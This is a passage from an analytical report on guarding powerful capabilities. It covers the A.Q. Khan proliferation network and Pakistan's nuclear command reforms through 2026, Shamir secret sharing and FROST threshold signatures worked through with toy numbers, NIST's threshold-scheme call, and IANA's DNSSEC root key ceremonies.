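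### A laboratory outside ordinary control

Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas rapidly to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Khan copied designs and supplier lists and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. The next year Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him his own enrichment project, separate from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and let him report directly to the head of government.

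Khan had this independence because other countries were trying to keep centrifuge parts from Pakistan, and he had to buy them quickly and secretly through front companies and middlemen. Pakistani governments gave him money without ordinary audits. Soldiers protected the laboratory at Kahuta from outside attack, but security inside was largely under Khan's influence. He also became a national hero, which made officials reluctant to question him. By the mid-1980s his purchasing network could sell as easily as it could buy, and hardly anyone around him was in a position to refuse him.

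| Buyer | When | What the network supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987, and again from about 1994 | Drawings and sample parts for an early centrifuge, then parts for about 500 more and drawings of a better model |
| North Korea | Mainly the late 1990s | Nearly two dozen centrifuges and technical coaching, by the later account of President Pervez Musharraf |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, uranium gas, a weapon design, and part of an order for 10,000 advanced machines |

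Someone claiming to speak for Khan also approached Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. Libya was the most ambitious customer. The network offered it a complete enrichment plant, with many parts made outside Pakistan, including at a factory in Malaysia. The weapon design, apparently Chinese, reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002.

The network collapsed in 2003. International inspectors in Iran found traces of highly enriched uranium on equipment later traced to Pakistan. In October, American and allied officials diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to Italy and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December and soon handed over its equipment and documents, including the weapon design.

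On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without the government's authorization. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent about five years under house arrest until a court in Islamabad lifted most of the restrictions in 2009, and he died in 2021. No Pakistani court tried him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

### What Pakistan's leaders knew

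Khan's confession supports the official account that he was a rogue insider who sold secrets for money and prestige. But it is weak evidence, because he received a pardon within a day and retracted the confession in 2008, saying he had taken the blame for others. The Libyan deal is better evidence, because private businessmen in Dubai, Europe and Malaysia arranged much of it, which gave Pakistani officials fewer chances to notice. Musharraf wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that he suspected Khan and ordered a search of an aircraft bound for North Korea, but the searchers found nothing. He took this as a sign that someone had warned Khan's people.

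The case for official complicity is strongest for the transfers to North Korea. The Pakistani state was buying missiles from North Korea, and The Wire, an Indian outlet very critical of Pakistan's army, says Pakistan paid for them with centrifuge technology that its military helped transfer. Pakistan has said it paid in cash. Khan claimed in 2008 that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that Musharraf must have known. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter, supposedly written by a North Korean official in 1998, describing a $3 million payment to a former army chief, Jehangir Karamat. Karamat denied receiving it, and Pakistani officials called the letter a fake.

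Suspicion over the nuclear transfers to Iran falls mainly on General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, who openly favoured closer military ties with Tehran. A former Pentagon official recalled Beg warning in 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off aid. Beg denied authorizing any transfer, and the first Iranian purchase came before he took command.

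The rogue-insider account therefore fits Libya best and North Korea worst. It is hard to believe that no senior officer knew whole centrifuges were leaving a guarded military site for a country the army was doing business with. But this doesn't establish that a government ever approved the sales as policy. Officers may have decided not to look closely at Khan because they needed his laboratory.

### Why rules on weapon use would not have stopped the sales

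A two-person rule at the launch site and a coded lock in every warhead would not have affected Khan's business, because he never tried to use a weapon. A centrifuge is industrial equipment, and his network could have one built abroad from a set of drawings. Copying the drawings left the originals in the safe, so an inspector who counted them would have found nothing missing.

The damage from a leaked weapon design is also harder to repair than the damage from a leaked launch code, because custodians can change the code but nobody can recall the design. Investigators later found electronic copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network and couldn't tell how many other copies existed.

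It might have helped to require instead that someone whom the laboratory's head neither appointed nor paid approve every removal of equipment and all access to the most sensitive files. Auditors would also have had to check the stock against independent records. Whether Khan's superiors were complicit is disputed. If he deceived them, an outside approver could have exposed him, but if senior officers wanted the North Korean deal, they would have supplied the second approval themselves.

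### The controls built from 2000

In February 2000, under Musharraf's military government, Pakistan announced a National Command Authority to decide nuclear policy and control the arsenal. The Strategic Plans Division, a military staff, serves as its secretariat and manages the arsenal day to day. The division also gained supervision over the laboratories, which had been the main gap in oversight in Khan's time. Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001, but the network still delivered the weapon design to Libya afterwards and kept shipping parts until 2003. The new bodies therefore either missed the sales or did not stop them.

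The authority's chairmanship has changed with Pakistan's politics. A 2007 ordinance made the president its chair. The Stimson Center lists the other members as the prime minister; the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior; the heads of the army, navy and air force; and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a senior officer who coordinated the three services. President Asif Ali Zardari handed the chair to the prime minister in 2009, and an act of parliament gave the authority a permanent legal basis in 2010.

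Although the chairman was a civilian, civilians did not manage the nuclear program. According to Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once worked at the Strategic Plans Division, nuclear matters belong exclusively to that division. He writes that the 2010 act made the division and the joint military headquarters above it the authority, in law and in practice, on all nuclear matters, acting on the prime minister's behalf.

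The existence of these bodies is a matter of public record. Most of what the world knows about the safeguards themselves comes from Pakistani officials:

- Officials describe a personnel reliability programme, with background checks that can take up to a year and further checks every two years. They have not published removal figures like those for the American programme.
- Khalid Kidwai, the division's first director general, said that Pakistan used a two-person rule, or a three-person rule for some tasks.
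- Samar Mubarakmand, a leading weapons scientist, said in 2004 that each warhead had a code lock. Officials have not disclosed how the locks work or how they compare with American permissive action links.
- Officials have indicated that Pakistan keeps warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, and many foreign analysts believe it. Kidwai also said that the weapons could be ready at short notice.

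American officials have at times expressed confidence in these arrangements but have not published the basis for it. The claims about them are plausible, because an army that fears losing its weapons to militants or a foreign raid has strong reason to secure them, but it also has strong reason to say they are secure regardless of how well they are protected.

Separate storage would be the most useful of these measures against an insider, since a thief would need accomplices at more than one site. It is also the first that Pakistan would give up in a crisis. The Nasr missile, built for battlefield use against Indian forces, has a range of only 60 to 70 km. Commanders would have to send it close to the front with its warhead, leaving only the code lock and the crew as safeguards.

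### The 27th Amendment

Pakistan changed the top of this structure in November 2025. The 27th Amendment to the constitution, which The Gazette of Pakistan (2025) published on 13 November, made the army chief also the Chief of Defence Forces and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs from 27 November. It also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, who oversees the nuclear forces and must come from the army. The prime minister appoints this commander on the army chief's recommendation.

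The army chief, Asim Munir, is also a field marshal. Under the amendment, a field marshal keeps his rank and uniform for life and has the same immunity from prosecution as the president. Parliament can remove him only by the procedure for removing a president, which requires a two-thirds vote. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) points out that a simple majority is enough to remove the prime minister. It attributes this protection to the Chief of Defence Forces, but the amendment's published text attaches it to the rank of field marshal, so a later chief without that rank would not have it.

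The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) sets the terms of the commander's post. The appointment lasts three years, and the prime minister can extend or renew it, again on the army chief's recommendation. No court may question the choice. Formally, the appointment requires two people, the army chief to recommend and the prime minister to appoint. But only the army chief can propose a name, and it is unclear whether the prime minister can reject it, because the constitution states that he "shall" appoint on the recommendation while the act states that he "may".

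Critics say one man is taking control of the arsenal. Chatham House wrote that Munir would have full command over the Strategic Plans Division. The Wire wrote that the use of nuclear weapons now depends entirely on his personal judgement, as it does on the leader's in North Korea. A more measured article in South Asian Voices, a Stimson Center publication, argued that the amendment writes into law power that army chiefs already held and weakens civilian oversight, even though the command authority formally survives.

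Supporters of the amendment argue that it reorganized the military without changing who decides to use nuclear weapons. It did not amend the clause of *The Constitution of Pakistan* that gives the federal government control and command of the armed forces, and the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. Supporters also say Pakistan needed a single commander who could direct all three services quickly in a crisis. This is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, and a divided command might well be slow when Indian missiles are minutes away.

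### What 2026 settled

The commander's post stayed empty for about eight months, until Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promoted Lieutenant General Aamer Raza to full general and appointed him on 24 July 2026 (Geo News, *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command*, 2026). Raza had been a senior staff officer under Munir. According to Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?*, he was eighth in seniority among the army's lieutenant generals and had never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's nuclear missile force. Rana Banerji, who ran the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence agency, is informed but hardly neutral. His *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* (2026) attributes the promotion partly to Raza's loyalty to Munir during the unrest of 2023.

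Two laws followed on 20 August. The Defence Forces Act gives the Chief of Defence Forces "operational command and control" of all the armed forces and makes him answerable to the federal government, according to Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military* (2026). He can also dismiss or retain officers, except those covered by the constitution's article on the armed forces. The law minister called the legislation technical. Opposition members complained that they had not received copies and walked out, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). The act went from cabinet approval to presidential assent in one day, Andreopoulos writes in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*.

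The second law, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), preserves the authority, so The Wire was wrong to report that the new command had replaced it. The law replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief throughout the 2010 act and makes the new commander a member.

If the membership otherwise follows the 2007 list without the president, the authority still has nine members, five civilians and four officers, but the officers are less independent than before. The seat of the chairman of the joint chiefs, who could come from any service, has in effect gone to an army general whom the army chief recommended. The heads of the navy and air force keep their seats, but they now serve in operations under the army chief, who is also a member. Although he can't dismiss them, the four officers are now more likely to agree, and they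 would need only one minister to form a majority.

The amendment removed a check that Pakistan had already stopped using, so the loss is smaller than it looks. The Indian Express' *Pakistan grants Army chief unprecedented legal power over all armed forces* (2026) notes that only army officers had chaired the joint chiefs since 1997, and that the chairman had no power to command the navy or air force. Still, a later government could have revived the check by appointing a chairman from outside the army, and would now have to change the constitution.

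Neither law settles who supervises the Strategic Plans Division in practice. Banerji expects the division's head to report to Raza, while the change to the 2010 act gives Munir whatever powers the old chairman had over the division. The Wire found almost no public information about whether the amendment had affected the two-person rule or the code locks.

The prime minister's vote in the authority protects against misuse only if the people who hold the weapons wait for it. Pakistan's army has overthrown civilian governments three times, most recently in 1999, when the country already had nuclear weapons. No public source establishes that the prime minister holds a code or device needed to unlock the weapons. Unless he does, the army could physically use them without his consent, even though the law requires it.

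## Splitting a key with mathematics: secret sharing and threshold signatures

A law that requires several votes does not stop people who can act without them. When a power depends on a cryptographic key, the key can be split mathematically so that it exists only as shares. Any number of shares below a threshold, k, is useless, so no guard or court has to enforce the threshold.

The best-known method comes from Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*, which takes up a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. If they use padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups cannot lack the same key, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has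 to carry 252 keys.

Splitting a numerical key into shares is far easier than fitting 462 locks. It also avoids having to choose between keeping one copy of the key, which a single accident could destroy, and keeping several, which gives a thief more chances to find one. Suppose the key is split into n = 2k − 1 shares, any k of which can recover it. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, for example, the owners can lose two shares and still recover the key with the other three, while a thief who copies two of those three cannot.

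### Points on a curve

Two points fix a straight line, and three fix a parabola. In general, k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1, a formula whose highest power of x is k − 1. Shamir's method hides the secret as the polynomial's value at x = 0 and gives each keyholder one other point.

The person who sets this up, called the dealer, first picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders. All arithmetic is then modulo that prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Suppose that the prime is 17, the secret is 11 and the threshold is three. The dealer picks two random coefficients, here 5 and 3, and forms

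f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x².

| Keyholder (x) | f(x) | Share (f(x) modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 53 | 2 |
| 4 | 79 | 11 |
| 5 | 111 | 9 |

To recover the secret, any three keyholders multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results. The weight for keyholder i is the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other two keyholders j. For keyholders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is

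3·2 − 3·16 + 1·2 = −40,

which is 11 modulo 17, because −40 + 51 = 11.

A different trio, keyholders 1, 4 and 5, gets the same answer. The first weight is 5/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 17 means multiplying by 6, since 3 × 6 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, so the weight is 5 × 6 = 30, which reduces to 13. The other two weights are 4 and 1. The sum is 13·2 + 4·11 + 1·9 = 79, which leaves 11 modulo 17.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

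Suppose a thief has the shares of keyholders 1 and 2. The secret is 3·2 − 3·16 + y, or y + 9 modulo 17, where y is the third keyholder's share. Since y could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret, the thief can't rule out any secret. Exactly one pair of coefficients fits the two stolen shares for each possible secret, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any pair. The thief is therefore no more likely to guess the secret than before the theft.

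More computing power does not help, because a computer could list all 17 polynomials that fit the shares but have no way to tell which is correct. By contrast, knowing half the digits of a weapon's code would make the full code much easier to guess.

This secrecy depends on the remainders. If the dealer had used ordinary whole numbers, the first two shares would have been 19 and 33. A thief who had both shares and knew that the secret and the coefficients were non-negative whole numbers could narrow the secret to 5, 7, 9, 11 or 13.

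The guarantee covers only what the shares reveal. If the secret opens a safe, a thief with no shares can still try all 17 numbers on the dial. Real keys are long enough to make trying every possibility infeasible.

Shamir pointed out several practical advantages. A share is no longer than the secret, and an institution can issue a sixth share, f(6) = 13, without changing the other five. It can also give some people more shares than others. In his example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque. Each executive holds one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. But anyone who corrupts or robs the president then has enough shares to recover the key.

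Removing a keyholder is harder, because a departing executive may have kept a copy of his share. Share refresh addresses this by giving the remaining keyholders points on a new polynomial with the same value at zero.

George Blakley independently invented secret sharing in the same year, according to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*. In his geometric scheme, with a threshold of three, the secret is a coordinate of a point in space and each share is a plane through that point. Three suitably chosen planes meet only at that point, while two meet in a line. Shamir called Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient than his own, and most later work builds on polynomials.

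### Doing without an honest dealer

The keyholders in the basic scheme have to trust the dealer. If the dealer gave keyholder 2 a share of 15 instead of 16, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 would recover 14 as the secret, while keyholders 1, 4 and 5 would recover 11. They might not discover the problem until they needed the key, and could then be locked out.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each keyholder check a share on the day it arrives. Paul Feldman's version, from 1987, relies on a calculation that is easy to do and, with large numbers, very hard to undo. In a toy version, the calculation is to raise 8 to some power modulo 103. The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The dealer publishes 8 raised to the secret and to each coefficient:

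8¹¹ = 23, 8⁵ = 14 and 8³ = 100 (modulo 103).

Keyholder 2 combines these public values as 23 × 14² × 100⁴, which is 13. If her share is correct, 8 raised to the share gives the same number, so she can check that her point lies on the polynomial without learning the polynomial. A share of 16 gives 13 and passes, while the false share of 15 gives 66 and fails.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, a scheme for signing with shares, and includes Feldman's check. It also requires all keyholders to have the same public values and to stop if they do not. Otherwise a dealer could give each keyholder a different set and pass every check.

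Feldman's public values reveal some information about the secret. In the toy version, anyone can list the 17 powers of 8, find 23 among them and read off the secret. With realistic numbers, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, but the secret is no longer safe from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Torben Pedersen published a remedy in 1991, in which the dealer mixes a second random polynomial into the public values so that they reveal nothing about the secret. However, a dealer with enough computing power could then cheat the check.

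Neither version protects against a dealer who appears honest but keeps a copy of the key. Connolly and colleagues require a dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them afterwards, but no keyholder can verify the deletion.

Distributed key generation avoids the problem by having no single dealer. Each keyholder picks a random number and deals shares of it to the whole group, with a check like Feldman's. Each then adds up the shares she has received, and the total is her share of the key, which is the sum of all the numbers. If five keyholders pick 4, 9, 15, 1 and 16, the key is 45 modulo 17, or 11, but none of them knows it. The key never exists in one place unless three or more of them pool what they have. A participant who waits to see the others' public values before choosing can still bias the key, so careful protocols make everyone commit to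 a choice first.

The FROST specification does not require a particular method of key generation, and it describes only the trusted dealer method in detail, in an appendix. A firm could therefore truthfully say that it signs with FROST even if one administrator once held the whole key. Anyone evaluating such a system needs to know how the key was generated as well as the threshold.

### Signing without assembling the key

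The key is also exposed when the keyholders use it. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, three executives insert their cards into a machine that rebuilds the key, signs and then destroys its copy. Shamir argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets, but someone who tampered with it beforehand could make it keep the key the next time three honest executives used it. That person could then sign cheques without them.

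A threshold signature lets the keyholders sign together without ever reassembling the key. Schnorr signatures suit this well because they need only addition and multiplication.

Take a single signer first. Her secret key is s, and her public key is P = gˢ, where g is a fixed public number, such as 8 in the toy version. To sign a message m, she picks a random number r, called a nonce because she may use it only once, and computes R = gʳ. She then puts R, P and m through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random, and calls the result c. Finally she computes

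z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair R and z. Anyone can check that gᶻ equals R × Pᶜ, which holds because both sides equal g raised to r + c·s. The nonce r hides the key s, since z alone could come from any s with a suitable r.

The secret s is a weighted sum of shares, so several keyholders can each compute part of z. FROST does this in two rounds, with a coordinator who passes messages and holds no secrets.

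1. Each chosen keyholder i picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator g raised to each.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these public values.
3. Each signer hashes the message, the list, the group's public key and her own number to get a binding factor bᵢ. Her combined nonce is rᵢ = dᵢ + bᵢ·eᵢ. The signers can all compute R, which is g raised to the sum of the combined nonces, from the public values, and they hash it with P and m to get c.
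4. Each signer returns zᵢ = rᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is her share and λᵢ is her weight, and deletes her nonces.
5. The coordinator adds up the zᵢ to get z.

The total is the sum of the nonces plus c times the sum of the weighted shares, which is r + c·s, just as for a single signer. Here are the toy numbers for keyholders 1, 2 and 3, if the hash gives c = 5:

| Keyholder | Share | Weight | Combined nonce | Part of the signature (modulo 17) |
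|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 + 5·3·2 = 40, or 6 |
| 2 | 16 | −3 | 3 | 3 − 5·3·16 = −237, or 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 + 5·1·2 = 26, or 9 |

The nonces add up to 29, which is 12 modulo 17, so R = 8¹² = 81 modulo 103. The three parts add up to z = 16. A verifier who knows only the public key, 23, accepts the signature because 8¹⁶ and 81 × 23⁵ both equal 13 modulo 103. Nobody computes the private key, 11, at any stage.

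In some earlier schemes, an attacker who took part in many signings at once could combine the honest signers' answers into a signature on a message those signers had never seen. FROST's binding factor prevents this forgery by tying each answer to one message and one list of signers.

A verifier can't distinguish a FROST signature from one made by a single signer. An institution can therefore introduce a threshold without changing anyone else's software. But it also means the signature doesn't record which three keyholders approved, so the institution has to keep its own record if it wants to investigate a bad approval.

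One dishonest signer can spoil a signature by returning a wrong number. The coordinator can identify the culprit by checking each signer's part of the signature against that signer's public value, then try again without them. Connolly and colleagues leave the problem of signers who stay silent to the surrounding system. In a 3-of-5 group with two saboteurs, a coordinator who drops at least one saboteur after each failure needs at most three attempts. A corrupt coordinator can block signing but cannot forge a signature, and the signers can work without a coordinator by sending their messages directly to each other.

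### What the proofs assume

The security proof for FROST covers a corrupt coordinator together with up to k − 1 corrupt keyholders. It doesn't estimate how likely a kth keyholder is to be corrupted, which depends on the people, their employers and their machines. The earlier warning about common-cause failure applies in full.

Security proofs also differ in the kind of attacker they cover. A static attacker must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one can watch first, then pick the weakest keyholders, as a real briber would. In an abstract posted by the IACR (2025), an association of cryptology researchers, Sourav Das, Ling Ren and Ziling Yang note that many practical threshold decryption schemes have security proofs only against static attackers.

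For small groups this gap matters little. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, an attacker can corrupt at most two participants without reaching the threshold, and there are only ten possible pairs. A proof can therefore rely on guessing the pair in advance, which succeeds one time in ten and weakens the guarantee by about a factor of ten. In a 51-of-100 arrangement there are about 10²⁹ possible groups of fifty, too many for such a guess to give a useful guarantee.

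A proof applies to the protocol on paper, so the code has to match it, and the random numbers have to be unpredictable. Reusing a nonce can reveal a keyholder's share. Suppose keyholder 1 uses her combined nonce of 10 again when the hash is 7 instead of 5. Her answer is 10 + 7·3·2 = 52, or 1 modulo 17, where before it was 6. Anyone who sees both answers can subtract them to cancel the nonce, leaving (7 − 5)·3 times her share. Solving this modulo 17 gives her share, 2. Because FROST's binding factors change, an attacker would usually need three answers rather than two, but could still recover the share. Connolly and colleagues therefore require signers to delete each nonce after use. They also have signers mix the share into the calculation that produces nonces, in case the random number generator is faulty.

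Even with a perfect protocol, the signers must decide which messages to sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that they check each message rather than sign whatever the coordinator sends. For a payment, this could mean checking that it is allowed and that the owners intend it. This is difficult in practice. Michael Adjedj and colleagues warn in another abstract on the IACR page that signing devices often have small displays and that attackers can trick their users into approving malicious requests. They propose a second party that takes part in every signature and refuses any message that breaks a set policy. This party is useful only if it learns what the message means through a channel that the attacker does not also control.

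Signing keys also lack the unconditional secrecy of Shamir's shares, whatever the threshold. Others need the public key to check a signature, and that key determines the secret one. In the toy version, an attacker with no shares can find the secret by looking up 23 in a list of powers. FROST's most common settings use a group with about 2²⁵² elements, far too many to list, and the best methods known for ordinary computers are still far too slow to find the secret. A large quantum computer could find it efficiently, without its owner having to corrupt any keyholders.

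### NIST's threshold project

Companies have used threshold signatures for years, but NIST has not yet standardized any. NIST published its first report on the subject in March 2019, a roadmap in July 2020, and draft notes on threshold Schnorr signatures in August 2022. After two public drafts, it released its formal call for submissions on 20 January 2026.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks teams for a technical specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a list of relevant patents. Some submissions will divide operations that NIST has already standardized, and their output must work with the ordinary versions, as a FROST signature does. Others may propose new kinds of cryptography. While the call was still in draft, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* (Brandao, 2025) explained that teams must prove security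 against keyholders who actively break the protocol. They need only give a technical argument for security against adaptive attackers, which suggests that NIST thought full proofs were too much to demand of every scheme.

Teams had to present a preview before making a full submission. By October 2026, NIST had collected 60 previews in three rounds, including one for FROST. In its call, NIST had planned for full submissions by 19 October, but it then decided to confirm the deadline only after the last preview talks, scheduled through 13 October. It expects to publish a first report on the submissions around 2027. That report may recommend further work, but the call does not commit NIST to producing a standard.

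The threat from quantum computers makes this timetable tighter. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, except in combination with a quantum-resistant scheme, and Brandão and Peralta confirm that this will apply to the threshold versions too. An institution that adopts FROST now and follows NIST's rules should therefore expect to replace or supplement it within about nine years. At least three of the teams are working on a threshold form of ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant signature standards. ML-DSA is harder to split than Schnorr, whose signature shares can simply be added together.

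## Key ceremonies: the DNS root and a lost election key

Threshold signatures let people use a key that never exists in one place, but the key that protects the top level of the domain name system (DNS), one of the internet's most important, is stored whole. The DNS translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Copies of the key are kept in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without releasing it. The threshold is the number of people who must gather to switch a module on. They do this in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important key.

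### What the root key signs

DNS originally had no strong way to prove that an answer was genuine. An extension called DNSSEC adds a chain of digital signatures. The root key, formally the key signing key (KSK), is at the top of the chain. It signs a second key, the zone signing key, which signs the records for top-level domains such as .org and .com. Software that checks the chain starts from the public half of the root key, called the trust anchor, which it accepts without further proof.

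If someone broke that trust, users could end up on malicious sites without realizing it, according to *Inside the Room* (2026) by ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names. A thief with the root key could sign his own zone signing key and use it to sign false records for any top-level domain. He would still have to get the false records to his victims, perhaps by controlling their network, but software that checks signatures would accept them.

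Losing the key would also do damage. Its signatures are valid for at most 21 days, and if nobody could replace them before they expired, software that checks signatures would start rejecting genuine answers.

The American company Verisign holds the zone signing key, and ICANN holds the root key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one of these keys from helping to control the other.

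### An afternoon in El Segundo

IANA keeps the root key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and usually holds four ceremonies a year. The ceremony on 12 August 2026 took place in El Segundo and was scheduled for four hours. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the aims were to sign Verisign's key for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two HSMs.

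Several barriers stand between the street and a working module.

| Barrier | Who can open it |
|---|---|
| Ceremony room, and the safe room inside it | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together, both staff |
| Equipment safe, which holds the HSMs | Either of two staff members who know the combination |
| Credentials safe, which holds the safe deposit boxes | Either of two other staff members |
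| Each deposit box | The crypto officer it belongs to, together with the administrator, who has a second key |
| The HSM itself | Any three of the site's seven crypto officers, with the credentials from their boxes |

Using the key therefore takes at least seven people in four roles. The crypto officers are experts from the technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says that IANA tries to have at least four officers at each ceremony in case one has a problem. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room while the first pair are in the safe room. A system administrator, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign also attend, and members of the public can volunteer as witnesses.

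IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out how a signing proceeds:

1. Before the day, Verisign sends a file with the public keys it wants signed. Staff compute the file's hash, which changes if anyone alters the contents, and confirm it with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call.
2. The administrator and the witness escort the others into the safe room. Staff open the two safes, and the officers take their credentials, in sealed tamper-evident bags, from their boxes.
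3. In the ceremony room, three officers' credentials go into the module one at a time. Cards that need a PIN all have the same one, 11223344, which IANA publishes. Enough officers to meet the threshold must stay for as long as the module is active.
4. The administrator loads Verisign's file. The software checks that it follows from the previous quarter's request, or a Verisign representative reads the hash aloud for the room to compare.
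5. The module signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that it overlaps with the next.
6. Staff copy out the results and switch off the module. They seal the equipment and credentials in bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

In August the module produced four versions of the quarter's signatures. IANA plans to replace the root key on 11 October 2026, as it did once before in 2018, and the four versions allow IANA to go ahead with the change, postpone it or reverse it.

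The internal witness checks each step against the script and records any departure. IANA streams the ceremony live and then publishes the annotated script, the footage from three audit cameras, and the logs from the signing computer and the module. It also publishes the computer's operating system with its hash, so outsiders can examine the software.

### What the locks prevent and what only a record can reveal

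ICANN says it chose these combinations of people so that the chance of finding a corrupt group large enough to use the key is below one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. That happens to be the rate in this report's own illustrations, so the claim is easy to check. At least three of the seven officers are corrupt with a probability of 0.38%. Each of the four staff positions has two possible holders at a site, and at least one of them is corrupt with a probability of 9.75%. Multiplying these gives

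0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in three million. If the site draws on four administrators and four witnesses, the number IANA prefers to have in total, the result rises to about 1.2 in a million, slightly above ICANN's limit.

The calculation assumes that nobody can bypass the officers. Their credentials never leave the building, the PIN is public, and only a metal box keeps the staff from the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the boxes open on film if the officers cannot attend and time is short. Four corrupt staff members in the right positions could drill them without permission. At the same 5% rate, the chance that such a group exists is about one in 11,000, more than 250 times the figure with the officers included. The four would also share an employer, so their corruption might not be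 independent.

ICANN presents the ceremonies as a reason for confidence that no single organisation has unilateral control. That is true of the normal procedure, but the physical barriers alone do not ensure it. The thresholds prevent misuse by outsiders and lone employees, but if a large enough group of ICANN's own staff colluded, the officers would mainly make the misuse hard to hide. The group would have to defeat the cameras and access logs, and the officers would find damaged boxes at the next ceremony.

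Witnesses and logs are also the main defence against the module signing the wrong data. Tampered signing software could request an extra signature while seven honest people watched an apparently normal ceremony, because nobody can check a digital signature by eye. An outsider could find the discrepancy by comparing the software, the logs and the published keys, but everyone may assume that somebody else has done so.

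Detecting a compromised key helps because IANA can then replace it. Replacing the key can't undo any earlier deception, and software around the world would have to adopt the new trust anchor.

### The stuck safe and the pandemic

In February 2020, staff preparing for a ceremony in El Segundo could not open one of the two safes because its lock had failed. ICANN postponed the ceremony by a few days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. IANA's procedure for a lost combination is similar. Staff force the safe open, check its contents, sign the logs and repair the lock, with an administrator in charge and a witness present.

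For those few days the combination protected nothing, and the evidence that nobody had tampered with the contents came from the seals and the people watching. The other safe and the officers' own keys still guarded against misuse, so the failure removed one of several barriers. Safe maintenance is now a separate event. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes scripts and footage of staff servicing both safes at Culpeper the day before the April ceremony.

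The delay did no harm because the new signatures were not needed until April. IANA must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, and it held the August 2026 ceremony 50 days before. The root can have so many barriers largely because its legitimate users can wait, whereas a missile crew has only minutes.

The pandemic was a more serious test. According to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, the outside representatives could not travel in 2020 or 2021, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. If each of the seven officers were independently absent 5% of the time, the chance of fewer than three being available would be about six in a million. But travel restrictions kept them all away at once, and the binomial model leaves out such common-cause failures.

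ICANN made two exceptions for the April 2020 ceremony. Officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff in advance and followed the ceremony remotely, and the module signed nine months of key sets instead of three.

Mailing the keys preserved part of the threshold, because staff still needed enough officers to consent. But an officer in the room can object to a suspicious step and take back her key, which an officer watching by video has already given up. Once the envelopes arrived, ICANN's staff had everything they needed to use the root key. The safeguards against misuse by staff were then tamper-evident packaging, cameras and the officers watching the stream.

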